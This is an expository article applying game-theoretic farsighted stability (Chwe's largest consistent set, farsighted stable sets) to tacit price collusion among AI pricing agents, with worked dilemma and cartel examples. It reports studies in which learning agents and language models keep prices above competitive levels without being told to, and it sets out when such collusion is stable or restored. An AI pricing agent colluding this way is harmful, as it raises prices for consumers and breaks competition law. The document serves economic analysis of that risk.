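# Farsighted stability and repeated collusion among AI agents

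## Tacit collusion and the question of what happens after a deviation

Two firms sell similar products on the same online marketplace, and each lets an AI agent set its price. Each agent's task is to maximize its own firm's profit. Nobody has told either agent to collude, and the agents cannot message each other. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, treat this situation as a risk to consumers because prices can still end up too high. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers hold prices, or other conduct, above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

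Either agent could win customers from the other by charging a little less, but the threat of retaliation can deter both from doing so. This is the standard explanation for tacit collusion. According to *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), sellers who meet repeatedly can keep prices high if each expects a price cut to provoke a reaction, usually a price war, that would cost it more than the cut would bring in. The threat is credible only if retaliating would be in the other seller's interest when the time comes. Whether a high price survives therefore depends on what follows a deviation and on whether the agents take that into account beforehand.

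Game theorists study a more general form of the same problem, called farsighted stability. They ask which arrangements survive when every group that could upset one looks ahead to the chain of moves it would set off. Michael Chwe published one such theory in 1994, long before anyone used learning software to set prices. Whether it can explain how long collusion between AI agents lasts is an open question.

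### Benchmarks and a two-seller example

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player gains by changing only its own. The competitive benchmark in this literature is the profit that sellers earn in the Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, where each sets a price once and no one can react later. The monopoly benchmark is the profit each would earn if a single owner set all the prices. Prices at the competitive benchmark can be above cost. In the main market simulated in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two firms sell differentiated products, and the margin over cost is about 47 percent at the competitive benchmark and roughly twice that under monopoly.

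Calvano and colleagues place observed profits between these two points with a profit index:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is the average profit per firm, πᴺ the competitive profit and πᴹ the monopoly profit. If the competitive profit is 10 and the monopoly profit 20, firms that earn 17 score 0.7. A positive score is not evidence of restraint until one knows what careless pricing would have earned. Agents that pick prices at random would score 0.38 in the market that Arslan and colleagues use, and Calvano and colleagues' agents would score about 0.12 just by rounding the competitive price up to the next price they can choose.

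A much smaller game is enough for most of the theory. Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, use these payoffs, with the first seller's payoff written first:

| | Second seller cooperates | Second seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| First seller cooperates | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| First seller defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a pricing version of this game, a seller cooperates by keeping its price high and defects by undercutting the other seller. Defecting always earns one unit more: 5 instead of 4 if the other seller cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, although both sellers would earn more if both cooperated. The profit index is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

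### Myopic stability and Harsanyi's objection

Nash equilibrium considers deviations by one player at a time, but the theories that led up to Chwe's also let groups deviate. In these theories, a coalition is any group of one or more players who can change the current outcome by acting together. One outcome dominates another if some coalition can move from the second to the first and every member gains. The core is the set of outcomes that no other outcome dominates.

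In the dilemma, either seller can undercut at 4, 4 and raise its payoff from 4 to 5. That leaves the rival with 0, and the rival can then undercut too and get 1. At 1, 1 neither seller gains by moving alone, since a seller that raises its price drops to 0. If sellers can only move alone, the core therefore contains only mutual defection. If they can also move together, they can go from 1, 1 to 4, 4. At every outcome, at least one seller then has a reason to leave, so the core is empty and can't be used to predict where the sellers end up.

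John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had proposed a subtler solution in 1944, the stable set. A set is stable if no outcome in it dominates another and every outcome outside it is dominated by at least one inside. Ray and Vohra (2013) point out in *The Farsighted Stable Set* that this definition is circular, because one can test whether a single outcome belongs to the core, but can test only a whole set for stability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a standard of behaviour that sustains itself once people accept it.

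With single moves only, the stable set of the dilemma has two members, 4, 4 and 1, 1. Mutual defection must belong to it because nothing dominates it. It dominates both lopsided outcomes, which therefore stay out. The only outcomes that dominate 4, 4 are those lopsided ones, and since they are outside the set, 4, 4 gets in. The reasoning resembles the story about retaliation. The seller that undercuts has 5 for a moment, the rival's answer brings both down to 1, and the gain does not last. (With joint moves the dominance relations run in a circle, and no stable set of this kind exists.)

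Dutta and Vohra (2017), in *Rational expectations and farsighted stability*, argue that both solutions are myopic because they rest on one-shot deviations. A coalition compares the outcome it leaves with the outcome its own move produces, and ignores later reactions. The stable set does account for the fact that an undercutter's gain will not last, but Harsanyi (1974), in *An Equilibrium-Point Interpretation of Stable Sets and a Proposed Alternative Definition*, found a flaw in how it does so.

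Ray and Vohra spell out his objection. Suppose a coalition can replace outcome x with outcome y, which it prefers, and some other coalition will then replace y with z. Von Neumann and Morgenstern would still count x as stable because y is only temporary. But the coalition at x should compare x with z, the final outcome. If it prefers z, the fact that y is temporary is no reason to stay at x, and it may have moved to y only to bring about z.

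In the dilemma with single moves, the objection changes nothing because the undercutter ends up with 1, down from 4. Changing one payoff makes the objection matter, because foresight can undermine collusion as well as protect it. Suppose the first seller's costs are so low that it earns 4.5 when both defect, while the rival still earns 1. The game is then no longer a true dilemma for the first seller, but every dominance relation stays the same, so the original stable set still contains (4, 4). If the first seller relied on the original theory, it would keep the high price and earn 4. If it looked ahead, it would undercut, wait for the rival to follow, and earn 4.5 from then on.

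Farsighted players may also make moves that hurt them at first. Harsanyi closes with a variant in which players may accept lower provisional payoffs to reach a better final one. For example, a seller may try to end a price war by raising its price, losing sales until its rival follows.

Dutta and Vohra point out a circularity in this reasoning. To judge a move by its final result, one has to know where the moves will stop, and they stop only at outcomes that are themselves stable. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, the working paper behind his 1994 article, Chwe (1993) developed a solution for coalitions that form freely, act in public, cannot sign binding contracts, and consider unlimited chains of reactions.

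### Two kinds of pricing agent

Much of the evidence on algorithmic pricing comes from Q-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, each agent keeps a table with one cell for every combination of a situation (the prices that both sellers charged in the last period) and an action (the price to charge now). The cell holds a running estimate of what that price is worth in the long run in that situation. After each period the agent updates the cell it has just used:

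Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, s′ is the situation that results, and α is the speed of learning. The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 cells. The agent fills them by choosing prices at random at first and then choosing the best-looking price more and more often, typically over hundreds of thousands of periods. It has no model of its rival, whose past prices are part of the situation. Any foresight it has comes from the term with δ, which reflects what followed similar choices before.

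A language model has already been trained on text when it enters the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) describe a pricing task to each model in plain language and instruct it to maximise the firm's long-run profit. After every period the model sees all the prices and the demand for its own product, but not the formula for demand. The instructions do not suggest retaliating against a low-priced competitor or avoiding price wars, and they do not mention that the competitor is a computer. The model writes out some reasoning before it sets a price, so it can in principle work out how a rival will respond to a cut and what would come after that, but it may not do so, or may look only a few steps ahead. Firms have started to use generative AI for pricing, and Fish and colleagues mention the airlines Delta and Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's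 second-hand platform Xianyu as examples.

### Emergence, equilibrium and durability

Suppose two such agents play the dilemma repeatedly. We can ask three questions about them: whether they ever reach 4, 4; whether, given how each of them reacts, a seller at 4, 4 would lose more later than it gains by taking 5 now; and whether they return to 4, 4 from 1, 1 after one of them has defected, by accident or otherwise. People use the word "collusion" in answering all three, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

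The general theory of repeated games identifies the possible equilibria of an industry, including collusive ones, but Ivaldi and colleagues note that it does not predict which will occur. For AI agents, whether collusion arises depends a good deal on how they learn. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, prove that a broad class of learning agents does not collude in markets like those Calvano and colleagues simulate, and that some agents outside the class can.

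Whether a high price is an equilibrium depends on the strategies behind it. Calvano and colleagues call high prices collusion only when a scheme of reward and punishment supports them. To check for one, they hold one agent's strategy fixed after learning has finished, work out the best reply to it, and compare that reply with what the other agent does. The check is sensible because agents can also charge too much by mistake. Calvano and colleagues point to earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learners with no memory and no regard for the future held back output even more than farsighted ones did, although they could not punish a rival. Arslan and colleagues also include conditions in which an agent neither sees its rival's price nor receives messages, and prices can rise there even though retaliation is impossible.

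Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. The definition of tacit collusion given at the outset is similarly broad. One can observe collusion in this sense from prices and costs alone, but finding it does not show whether the agents are in equilibrium.

Durability is how long an arrangement lasts, and whether it returns after a deviation, a newcomer or a change of agent. An equilibrium is not necessarily durable. In an equilibrium, neither agent gains by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same, but agents that keep learning change their strategies, and a firm may replace its agent overnight. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, observe that even when learning leads to an equilibrium, it remains open which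 outcome will emerge and persist. At least in principle, a price that is not an equilibrium may also last for a long time if neither agent ever tries the profitable undercut. Calvano and colleagues count a simulation as settled once both strategies have stayed constant for 100,000 periods, which is good evidence that the learning has stabilized but not evidence of how the pair would cope with a third seller.

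### From Chwe's coalitions to AI agents

Chwe's theory bears most directly on durability, and no published study appears to apply its solutions to AI agents of either kind. The nearest work uses myopic tests. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, let language models sort themselves into teams, and count a division into teams as stable mainly when no single agent would rather be in another one. This test leaves out what the remaining agents would do after a switch. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) lets each model look a limited number of steps ahead when deciding whether to stay, but applies the same single-agent test to the result, so a group might still gain by leaving together. Farsighted stable sets appear in *Cooperation and Competition when Bidding for Complex Projects* (2014), which concerns teams of bidders and involves no learning agents. In those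 games the set can be empty.

Chwe's conclusions may still hold for pricing agents, but each of his assumptions must be checked in that setting. The absence of binding contracts seems unproblematic, since competition law usually bans explicit collusion. Public action is plausible only on a marketplace where sellers can look up each other's prices. Joint moves are harder to picture between two agents whose only contact is the prices they charge, and getting from 1, 1 to 4, 4 in one step of the dilemma requires a joint move. The timing of payoffs also differs, because Harsanyi's coalitions care only about where a chain of moves ends, whereas a seller earns or loses money in every period of a price war. Unlimited foresight is probably the most doubtful assumption, since a Q-learning agent does not work through chains of reactions, and only experiments can show how far a language model does.

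## How Chwe's theory decides which outcomes are stable

Chwe's theory describes a game using only a set of players, a set of outcomes, each player's ranking of the outcomes, and, for any two outcomes x and y, a list of the coalitions, if any, that can replace x with y. In a pricing game, an outcome is a combination of prices, one for each seller. Suzuki and Muto let a coalition move between two outcomes whenever the players outside it do the same thing in both. A single seller can therefore change only its own price, and can always change it back.

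Play begins at some outcome, the status quo. Coalitions move in no fixed order. Any coalition that is able to move may do so, everyone sees the move, and any other coalition may then respond. A coalition's members are not bound to each other after they move, so two sellers that raise their prices together can act separately afterwards. When no coalition wants to move any more, the current outcome is final. Dutta and Vohra make explicit that players receive their payoffs only once, at this final outcome.

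Mauleon and Vannetelbosch (2014), in *Farsightedness and Cautiousness in Coalition Formation Games with Positive Spillovers*, see an advantage in the theory not specifying who proposes what to whom, and when. Models that do specify this give results that depend heavily on those details, and they assume that players who have joined a coalition must stay in it. Sellers on an online marketplace usually have no such protocol, since each can change its price at any moment.

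### Indirect dominance

An outcome y indirectly dominates an outcome x if there is a chain of outcomes x₀, x₁, …, xₘ, with x₀ = x and xₘ = y, and a coalition Sᵢ for each step such that

- Sᵢ can move from xᵢ to xᵢ₊₁, and
- uⱼ(y) > uⱼ(xᵢ) for every player j in Sᵢ,

where uⱼ is player j's payoff. Every coalition in the chain compares the end of the chain with the outcome it is about to leave. If the chain has a single step, this is the ordinary dominance used to define the core.

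*Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) gives an example in which a player starts by giving up everything. A bankrupt firm leaves 7 to four creditors, three with large claims and one with a claim of only 4. Suppose the large creditors currently get 2 each and the small creditor gets 1. The small creditor proposes to give all 7 to the third large creditor. The first two, who now have nothing, respond by proposing to give everything to the small creditor. This leaves all three large creditors with nothing, so they have a reason to act together. Together they can secure 3, which is the 7 less the small creditor's claim. They take 1 each, leaving the small creditor with 4. Everyone who moved prefers this final division to the one they moved from, so it indirectly dominates the original division.

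The example also shows that the stable outcomes depend heavily on which moves are allowed. A creditor who can't secure anything alone can still dictate how the others share the money. Harsanyi took this feature from von Neumann and Morgenstern. Ray and Vohra object to it because it can completely change which outcomes are stable once players look ahead. Pricing games don't have this problem, because a seller sets only its own price and demand determines the rival's profit.

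In the two-seller dilemma, CC is mutual cooperation (4, 4), DD is mutual defection (1, 1), CD is the outcome in which only the first seller cooperates (0, 5), and DC is the outcome in which only the second does (5, 0). Suppose the first seller tries to end a price war by raising its price alone, from DD to CD, in the hope that the second will follow to CC. If this worked, the first seller's payoff would rise from 1 to 4. But the second seller earns 5 at CD and would earn only 4 at CC, so it would not follow, and the chain would stop at CD. Under the definition, the second seller compares these two payoffs even though the first seller would soon cut its price again and the 5 would not last.

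### The farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set

The farsighted stable set is von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set with indirect dominance in place of ordinary dominance. No outcome in the set indirectly dominates another in the set (internal stability), and every outcome outside the set is indirectly dominated by some outcome in it (external stability).

Chwe's 1994 article gives the formal definition, but Ray and Vohra note that the idea is Harsanyi's. Harsanyi had considered two versions of farsighted dominance, one of which also required every coalition to gain immediately from its own move. Kimya (2022) reports in *Coalition Formation Under Dominance Invariance* that the version with Chwe's wording became standard.

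Chwe's own proposal was the largest consistent set. A set V is consistent if it contains exactly those outcomes x that pass this test:

Whenever a coalition S can move from outcome x to outcome y, V contains an outcome z that either is y or indirectly dominates y, and at least one member j of S is no better off at z than at x (uⱼ(z) ≤ uⱼ(x)).

The largest consistent set is the consistent set that contains all the others. An outcome is in the set if every move away from it is deterred. After a move, play may stop immediately or continue along some chain to another stable outcome. The move is deterred if at least one of these possible stopping points leaves at least one of the movers no better off than before the move.

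Suzuki and Muto show that exchanging "there is" and "for every" at two places in the definition of a consistent set turns it into the definition of a farsighted stable set. In a farsighted stable set, deviators are optimistic, and a coalition leaves an outcome if at least one possible continuation would make all its members better off. In the largest consistent set, deviators are cautious, and a coalition leaves only if every possible continuation would do so. Neither kind of deviator estimates what a rival will probably do, and critics have objected to both attitudes.

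The cautious version is useful mainly for ruling out outcomes. Béal and colleagues stress that a chain of indirect dominance is only a possible course of events, so Mauleon and Vannetelbosch trust the largest consistent set when it eliminates an outcome, but much less as a guide to which of the remaining outcomes will occur. Even players who fear the worst would leave an outcome outside the set, so if AI agents held a price outside it for a long time, this would count against the theory as a description of them. A price inside the set would only weakly support the theory.

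### Uniqueness, existence and inclusion

Every game has exactly one largest consistent set. Adding possible stopping points to a set never removes a deterrent, so an outcome that passes the test against one set also passes it against any larger set that contains the first. The largest consistent set is therefore the union of all sets whose members pass the test against their own set.

Mauleon and Vannetelbosch use the same fact to set out a procedure for computing the largest consistent set. The procedure starts with all outcomes and removes every outcome with at least one move away from it that no possible stopping point deters. Each later round repeats the test on the outcomes that remain and counts only these as possible stopping points. If the number of outcomes is finite, the procedure ends after finitely many rounds, and the remaining outcomes form the largest consistent set.

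The largest consistent set is never empty when there are finitely many outcomes. This covers the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, where two sellers with 15 possible prices each have 225 outcomes. With infinitely many outcomes, the set can be empty. For example, it is empty if a single player can always move to a higher number and always prefers the higher number. Nothing deters the player from moving up, so the first round of elimination removes every outcome. Chwe proved that the set is nonempty under a certain condition, but only for outcomes that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Xue (1997), in *Nonemptiness of the largest consistent set*, relaxed this restriction to cover models with continuous choices, such as the Cournot oligopoly, in which firms choose quantities. As Kimya states Xue's result, the set is nonempty if no infinite sequence of outcomes exists in which each later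 outcome indirectly dominates all the earlier ones. The set is then also externally stable, which means that a chain of willing moves leads into it from every outcome outside.

A farsighted stable set may not exist even in a tiny game. Kimya gives an example with three players, any two of whom can pair up:

| Pairing | Payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 | Who can break it up, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 1 with 3 | 1, 0, 2 | Players 1 and 2 pair up, and both gain |
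| 1 with 2 | 2, 1, 0 | Players 2 and 3 pair up, and both gain |
| 2 with 3 | 0, 2, 1 | Players 1 and 3 pair up, and both gain |

No stable set can contain two of these pairings, because one of them would dominate the other. A set with only one pairing is not stable either, because that pairing dominates only one of the other two. The largest consistent set contains all three. For example, player 1 could leave player 3 for player 2 and raise its payoff from 1 to 2, but player 2 might then leave to pair with player 3, and player 1 would end up with a payoff of 0. Other games have many farsighted stable sets, and the theory does not select one of them.

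Chwe also proved that any farsighted stable set lies inside the largest consistent set. Suppose a coalition moves from an outcome x in a farsighted stable set K to another outcome y. If y is in K, let z be y. If not, external stability guarantees a chain from y to some outcome z in K. If every member of the coalition preferred z to x, then z would indirectly dominate x, because the coalition's move could be added to the start of the chain. Internal stability rules this out, so at least one member does not gain, and z deters the move.

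### The dilemma, round by round

Suppose first that each seller can change only its own price. There are then no chains of indirect dominance longer than one step, so the relations are the same as for myopic sellers: DC and CD each dominate CC, and DD dominates DC and CD. The first round of elimination looks like this (the second seller's moves are mirror images, and DC goes for the same reason as CD):

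| Outcome | Move by the first seller | Where play might stop | First seller's payoff there | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC (4, 4) | Cuts its price, to DC | DC or DD | 5 or 1, against 4 now | DD |
| CD (0, 5) | Cuts its price, to DD | DD | 1, against 0 now | None, so CD goes |
| DD (1, 1) | Raises its price, to CD | CD or DD | 0 or 1, against 1 now | CD or DD |

In the second round, only CC and DD count as stopping points. CC stays because a seller that undercuts still risks ending up at DD. DD stays because a seller that raises its price alone can only expect to return to DD, with the same payoff of 1. The procedure ends with both outcomes in the set, and Suzuki and Muto find that this pair is also the only farsighted stable set.

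The sellers keep colluding despite the temptation to undercut each other. But if an accident takes them to DD, neither has a reason to move back first, however far ahead it looks.

If the sellers can also move together, they can go straight from DD to CC, and both gain. This also makes a longer chain possible, in which the second seller at DC cuts its price to reach DD, expecting both sellers to then raise their prices. CC therefore indirectly dominates DC and, by symmetry, CD. The rounds are now as follows.

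| Round | Move | Where play might stop | Movers' payoffs there | Deterrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CC to DC, by the first seller, with 4 now | DC, DD or CC | 5, 1 or 4 | DD or CC |
| 1 | CD to DD, by the first seller, with 0 now | DD or CC | 1 or 4 | None, so CD goes |
| 1 | DD to CD, by the first seller, with 1 now | CD, DD or CC | 0, 1 or 4 | CD or DD |
| 1 | DD to CC, by both, with 1 each now | CC, DC or CD | (4, 4), (5, 0) or (0, 5) | DC or CD |
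| 2 | DD to CC, by both, with 1 each now | CC | (4, 4) | None, so DD goes |
| 2 | CC to DC, by the first seller, with 4 now | DD or CC | 1 or 4 | DD or CC |
| 3 | CC to DC, by the first seller, with 4 now | CC | 4 | CC |

DD survives the first round because either seller may fear that, if both raise their prices, the other will undercut and leave it with 0. By the second round the lopsided outcomes have been eliminated, so neither seller expects play to stop there, and the two can leave DD together without risk. CC survives every round because joint moves away from it also leave at least one seller no better off. It is the only outcome in the largest consistent set, and Suzuki and Muto show that it also forms the only farsighted stable set. They conclude that joint moves are necessary to exclude inefficient outcomes, though the sellers don't need to be able to make binding agreements.

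Joint moves also weaken the reason not to undercut. With individual moves, a seller that undercuts faces a permanent drop from 4 to 1. With joint moves, the price war is unstable and leads back to CC, so the undercutter ends up neither better nor worse off. Under Chwe's definition, the lack of a gain is enough to deter undercutting.

Whether an outcome is stable can depend on whether a coalition will move when some of its members are indifferent. In an example from Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, player 1 can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by leaving a partnership with player 2. Players 2 and 3 could then join together, which would reduce player 1's payoff to 0. Player 2 would gain from this, but player 3 gets 0 either way. If a coalition moves only when all its members gain, players 2 and 3 won't join together, so nothing deters player 1 from leaving and the original partnership is unstable. If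 a coalition can move when at least one member gains and none loses, the risk of ending up with 0 deters player 1, and the partnership is stable.

### Many prices instead of two

Sellers normally have more than two prices to choose from. Suzuki and Muto approximate this by letting each seller choose a degree of cooperation s between 0 and 1. (Formally, s is the probability of cooperating, but they report similar results for a finite number of intermediate actions.) With the payoffs of the dilemma this gives

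u₁ = 1 − s₁ + 4s₂ and u₂ = 1 − s₂ + 4s₁.

Full cooperation lowers a seller's payoff by 1 and raises its rival's by 4. A seller that does not cooperate at all is guaranteed a payoff of at least 1, so an outcome is individually rational if both sellers get 1 or more. This holds when neither cooperates more than four times as much as the other, which covers three quarters of all possible combinations of cooperation levels.

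The largest consistent set now consists of all these outcomes, whether or not the sellers can move together. The outcomes range from mutual defection to full cooperation, or from 0 to 1 on the profit index. Suzuki and Muto conclude that the set is not a useful prediction here.

DD is stable again because one seller can exploit the other in a new way. Suppose both move from DD to CC. The second seller might then reduce its cooperation from 1 to ¼, which would give it 4.75 and leave the first seller with 1. The first seller already had 1 at DD, so the joint move might gain it nothing, and that possibility is enough to deter it. In the game with two prices, this deterrent disappeared after the first round because the exploited seller got 0 and was certain to leave. Here it gets 1 and may stay. If it stopped cooperating, it would get 2 at first, but the second seller would respond by ending its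 remaining cooperation, and both would end up with 1.

The largest consistent set is also inclusive in games other than the dilemma. Béal and colleagues study games in which a coalition can divide its earnings freely among its members, and the candidate outcomes are the efficient and individually rational divisions. The largest consistent set contains all of these divisions when there are at least four players and merging two groups always increases their joint earnings.

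The results for farsighted stable sets do depend on whether joint moves are allowed. If sellers can only move individually, there are infinitely many such sets. One consists of all outcomes in which both sellers cooperate to the same degree. If one seller cooperates more than the other, it can gain by cutting back to the other's level. If a seller goes below the common level, its rival only matches it. Every farsighted stable set of this kind contains mutual defection, and every individually rational outcome belongs to at least one of them. The prediction is again weak, and Suzuki and Muto compare it to the folk theorem for repeated games, which allows a similar range of equilibrium outcomes.

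If the sellers can move together, a farsighted stable set usually consists of a single efficient outcome, meaning one where neither seller could earn more without the other earning less. Full cooperation by both sellers is one such outcome. Another is full cooperation by the first seller and half by the second, with payoffs of 2 and 4.5. No farsighted stable set contains both, because each outcome indirectly dominates the other. A seller that prefers the other division can start a price war, expecting that the two will later settle on the terms it wants. Which division prevails depends on what the sellers already expect, and the theory does not explain where that expectation comes from.

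In two exceptional cases, mutual defection (DD) remains stable alongside one efficient outcome. One seller gets only 1 in that outcome, the same as under DD, and so has no reason to help bring it about.

These sharper results come from foresight. With ordinary dominance and joint moves, Suzuki and Muto find several quite different types of stable set. In one, mutual defection is the only individually rational outcome, while others contain full cooperation or even the fully lopsided outcomes. But the sharper results also depend on optimism, because the first seller has to leave DD without worrying, as a cautious seller would, that its rival might cut back to ¼ afterwards.

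### What AI agents would have to satisfy

These results apply to a group of AI agents only if the agents and their market meet the following conditions. The comparisons with pricing agents are inferences from the definitions, not published findings.

- The players stay the same. When a third seller arrives or a firm replaces its agent with one that has different aims, the result is a new game with its own stable outcomes.
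- Each agent knows which outcomes are possible, who can bring them about and how the others rank them. The undercutter at CC has to know that its rival would rather earn 1 than 0.
- Each agent sees a move before anyone responds to it. Agents that all set their prices at the same moment in every period do not fit this description directly.
- No agent can commit itself. A seller that ties itself to a fixed rule for matching its rival's price has a power that Chwe's players lack.
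- Moves come to an end, and agents care only about where they end.
- Agents move only when they expect to gain. A Q-learning agent that tries out random prices makes moves that belong to no chain of indirect dominance.
- Agents anticipate replies, replies to those replies, and so on, and expect others to do the same. The two-price dilemma demands little of this. With individual moves, the undercutter has to foresee one response. With joint moves, each seller also has to trust that the other has already ruled out the lopsided outcomes.
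- Agents agree on which outcomes are stable. This is most demanding where there are many farsighted stable sets, since two agents with different divisions of the profit in mind may each start a price war to get their way.
- When several continuations are possible, agents judge a move by the best one or by the worst one, depending on the solution. An agent that weighs the continuations by their probability fits neither.
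- Agents can move together. If they cannot, mutual defection is as stable as cooperation in the two-price dilemma, and nothing in the theory brings a high price back once it has collapsed.

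## What the theory predicts for cartels

With more than two sellers, a firm can stay out of the cartel, sell as much as it likes, and profit from the high price that the others maintain. Economists have applied farsighted stability to this problem in a model of price leadership.

### A cartel and its outsiders

The model comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). Identical firms sell the same good, and some of them form a cartel. The cartel sets the price that maximises its members' joint profit. The outsiders take this price as given and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals the price. The cartel serves the remaining demand, and its members share the output equally.

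An outsider always earns more than a member, because both sell at the same price but members hold back output to keep that price up. Members still want the cartel to grow. A larger cartel could keep the old price and total output but produce more cheaply by spreading its production more evenly. It can then choose a more profitable price. Every firm also earns more with a cartel of any size than with none. George Stigler described the resulting difficulty in 1950, writing that a firm promoting a merger would get from the others "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

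The model leaves out the important temptation for a member to secretly exceed its share of the output, because a firm can only be in the cartel or out of it. It assumes the discipline that needed explaining in the two-seller dilemma, so the only open question is who joins. The model also allows just one cartel. Khan and Peeters (2025), in *Stability of multiple cartels in differentiated markets*, allow several and find that, apart from one knife-edge case, stable markets contain only multiple small cartels.

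In an example from d'Aspremont and colleagues, demand is n(1 − p) for n firms, and producing q units costs q²/2. With five firms, demand is 5(1 − p). An outsider produces q = p, because its marginal cost is q. If s is the cartel's share of the firms, the cartel's best price is 2/(4 − s²), and the profits are

member: 1 / (2(4 − s²))

outsider: 2 / (4 − s²)²

The table gives these profits multiplied by 1,000.

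| Firms in the cartel | Price | Each member earns | Each outsider earns | What a single myopic firm would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 125.0 | Join |
| 1 | 0.505 | 126.3 | 127.5 | Join |
| 2 | 0.521 | 130.2 | 135.6 | Join |
| 3 | 0.549 | 137.4 | 150.9 | Nothing |
| 4 | 0.595 | 148.8 | 177.2 | Leave |
| 5 | 0.667 | 166.7 | – | Leave |

(The competitive point here is the one at which every firm takes the price as given. It differs from the Nash benchmark in the profit index.)

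D'Aspremont and colleagues call a cartel stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, once the cartel has adjusted its price. At least one stable size always exists when the number of firms is finite. If firms join one at a time until the next one would not gain, the cartel is stable, because the last firm to join has no reason to leave. In the example, three members is the only stable size in any industry with four or more firms. Three firms out of 100 barely affect the price, so on this view collusion in a large industry hardly matters.

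### What happens after the first exit

Diamantoudi (2005), in *Stable cartels revisited*, objects that these firms look ahead inconsistently. A firm that considers leaving anticipates that the remaining members will change the price, but not that they might leave too. A member of the five-firm cartel earns 166.7 and leaves because it would earn 177.2 as the only outsider. But with four members left, a second firm can raise its profit from 148.8 to 150.9 by leaving too. The cartel then settles at three members and the first firm to leave earns 150.9, less than its original 166.7, so a farsighted firm would have stayed.

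Diamantoudi turns this reasoning into a version of indirect dominance between cartel sizes, in which firms join or leave one at a time. She proves that exactly one stable set of sizes always exists. Nakanishi and Kamijo (2008), in *Constructive Proof of Existence and Characterization of the Farsighted Stable Set*, give a procedure for finding it:

1. Write down size 1. Then add the smallest size at which a member earns at least as much as an outsider does at the last size written down. Repeat until there is no such size.
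2. Starting from the largest size on the list and working down, delete every smaller size that it indirectly dominates.

For the five firms, the first step gives cartel sizes of 1, 2, 3 and 5. It skips 4 because a member of a four-firm cartel earns 148.8, less than the 150.9 an outsider earns when the cartel has three members. The second step eliminates 1 and 2 because firms gain by joining until there are three members. It does not eliminate 3 in favor of 5, because two more outsiders would have to join in turn, and the second would earn 166.7 instead of 177.2. The stable sizes are therefore 3 and 5.

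Farsighted firms therefore stay in the five-firm cartel, which myopic firms would leave. But if two members leave for any reason, the remaining three-firm cartel is also stable, and no sequence of single entries restores the five-firm cartel.

Nakanishi and Kamijo also analyze a case with twenty firms. The only myopically stable size is again 3, while the farsighted stable sizes are 3, 5, 7, 10, 14 and 18. They prove that the largest farsighted stable size is always efficient, but the smaller ones need not be. The theory with single moves therefore allows both large and small cartels.

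Which firms belong to a cartel matters, as well as how many. Kamijo and Nakanishi, in *Stability of Price Leadership Cartel*, note that a farsighted member may leave because it expects an outsider to take its place. In the five-firm example, suppose a member of a three-firm cartel leaves. Each outsider now earns 135.6 and could earn 137.4 by joining. If one does, the cartel is back to three members, and the firm that left earns 150.9 instead of the 137.4 it earned as a member. Two three-firm cartels with different members therefore cannot both belong to the same farsighted stable set. Kamijo and Nakanishi's result implies that each such set in the example contains the five-firm cartel and one three-firm cartel, which can be any of the ten possible.

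### When firms can move together

Kamijo and Muto (2008), in *Farsighted coalitional stability of price leadership cartel*, also track which firms are members, but they let any group of firms join or leave together. They prove that each efficient cartel on its own forms a farsighted stable set, and that there are no other farsighted stable sets. The proof uses only the general profit comparisons described above, so it does not depend on the example's demand and cost functions.

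The full cartel is always efficient. A smaller cartel is efficient if its outsiders earn more than they would as members of the full cartel. With five firms, only four-firm cartels meet this condition, because the one outsider earns 177.2 instead of 166.7. Each of the six farsighted stable sets consists of one cartel, either the full cartel or one of the five possible four-firm cartels.

In Chwe's framework, a firm gains nothing by leaving the five-firm cartel if all firms regard the full cartel as the only stable outcome. Suppose firm 1 leaves. Its profit rises from 166.7 to 177.2, while the other four firms earn 148.8 each. Those four then dissolve the cartel, which lowers every firm's profit to 125.0, because they expect all five firms to form the full cartel again and earn 166.7 each. Firm 1 rejoins because it also prefers 166.7 to 125.0. Its gain from leaving was temporary, and temporary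 profits don't count in this framework.

Joint moves weaken the deterrent, as they do in the two-seller dilemma. If firms could only move individually, firm 1 would have ended up with 150.9, less than it started with.

The firms could just as well regard the cartel of firms 2 to 5 as the only stable outcome. Firm 1 would then leave the full cartel and stay out. The others could still dissolve their cartel, but they would expect to end up in the same four-firm cartel, so they would have no reason to do it. If firm 2 also left, the three remaining members would get 137.4 each. They would dissolve their cartel, firms 2 to 5 would form the four-firm cartel again, and firm 2 would return to 148.8.

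So the others would respond to firm 2's exit but tolerate firm 1's, although the two firms are identical and only expectations about them differ. The outsider earns about 19 percent more than each member, so every firm would like to be the outsider, but the theory doesn't determine which one will be. Each four-firm cartel indirectly dominates the other four, because a member that wants to replace the outsider can leave, expecting the cartel to dissolve and regroup without it. Identical pricing agents would face the same problem and would need some other way to settle who stays out.

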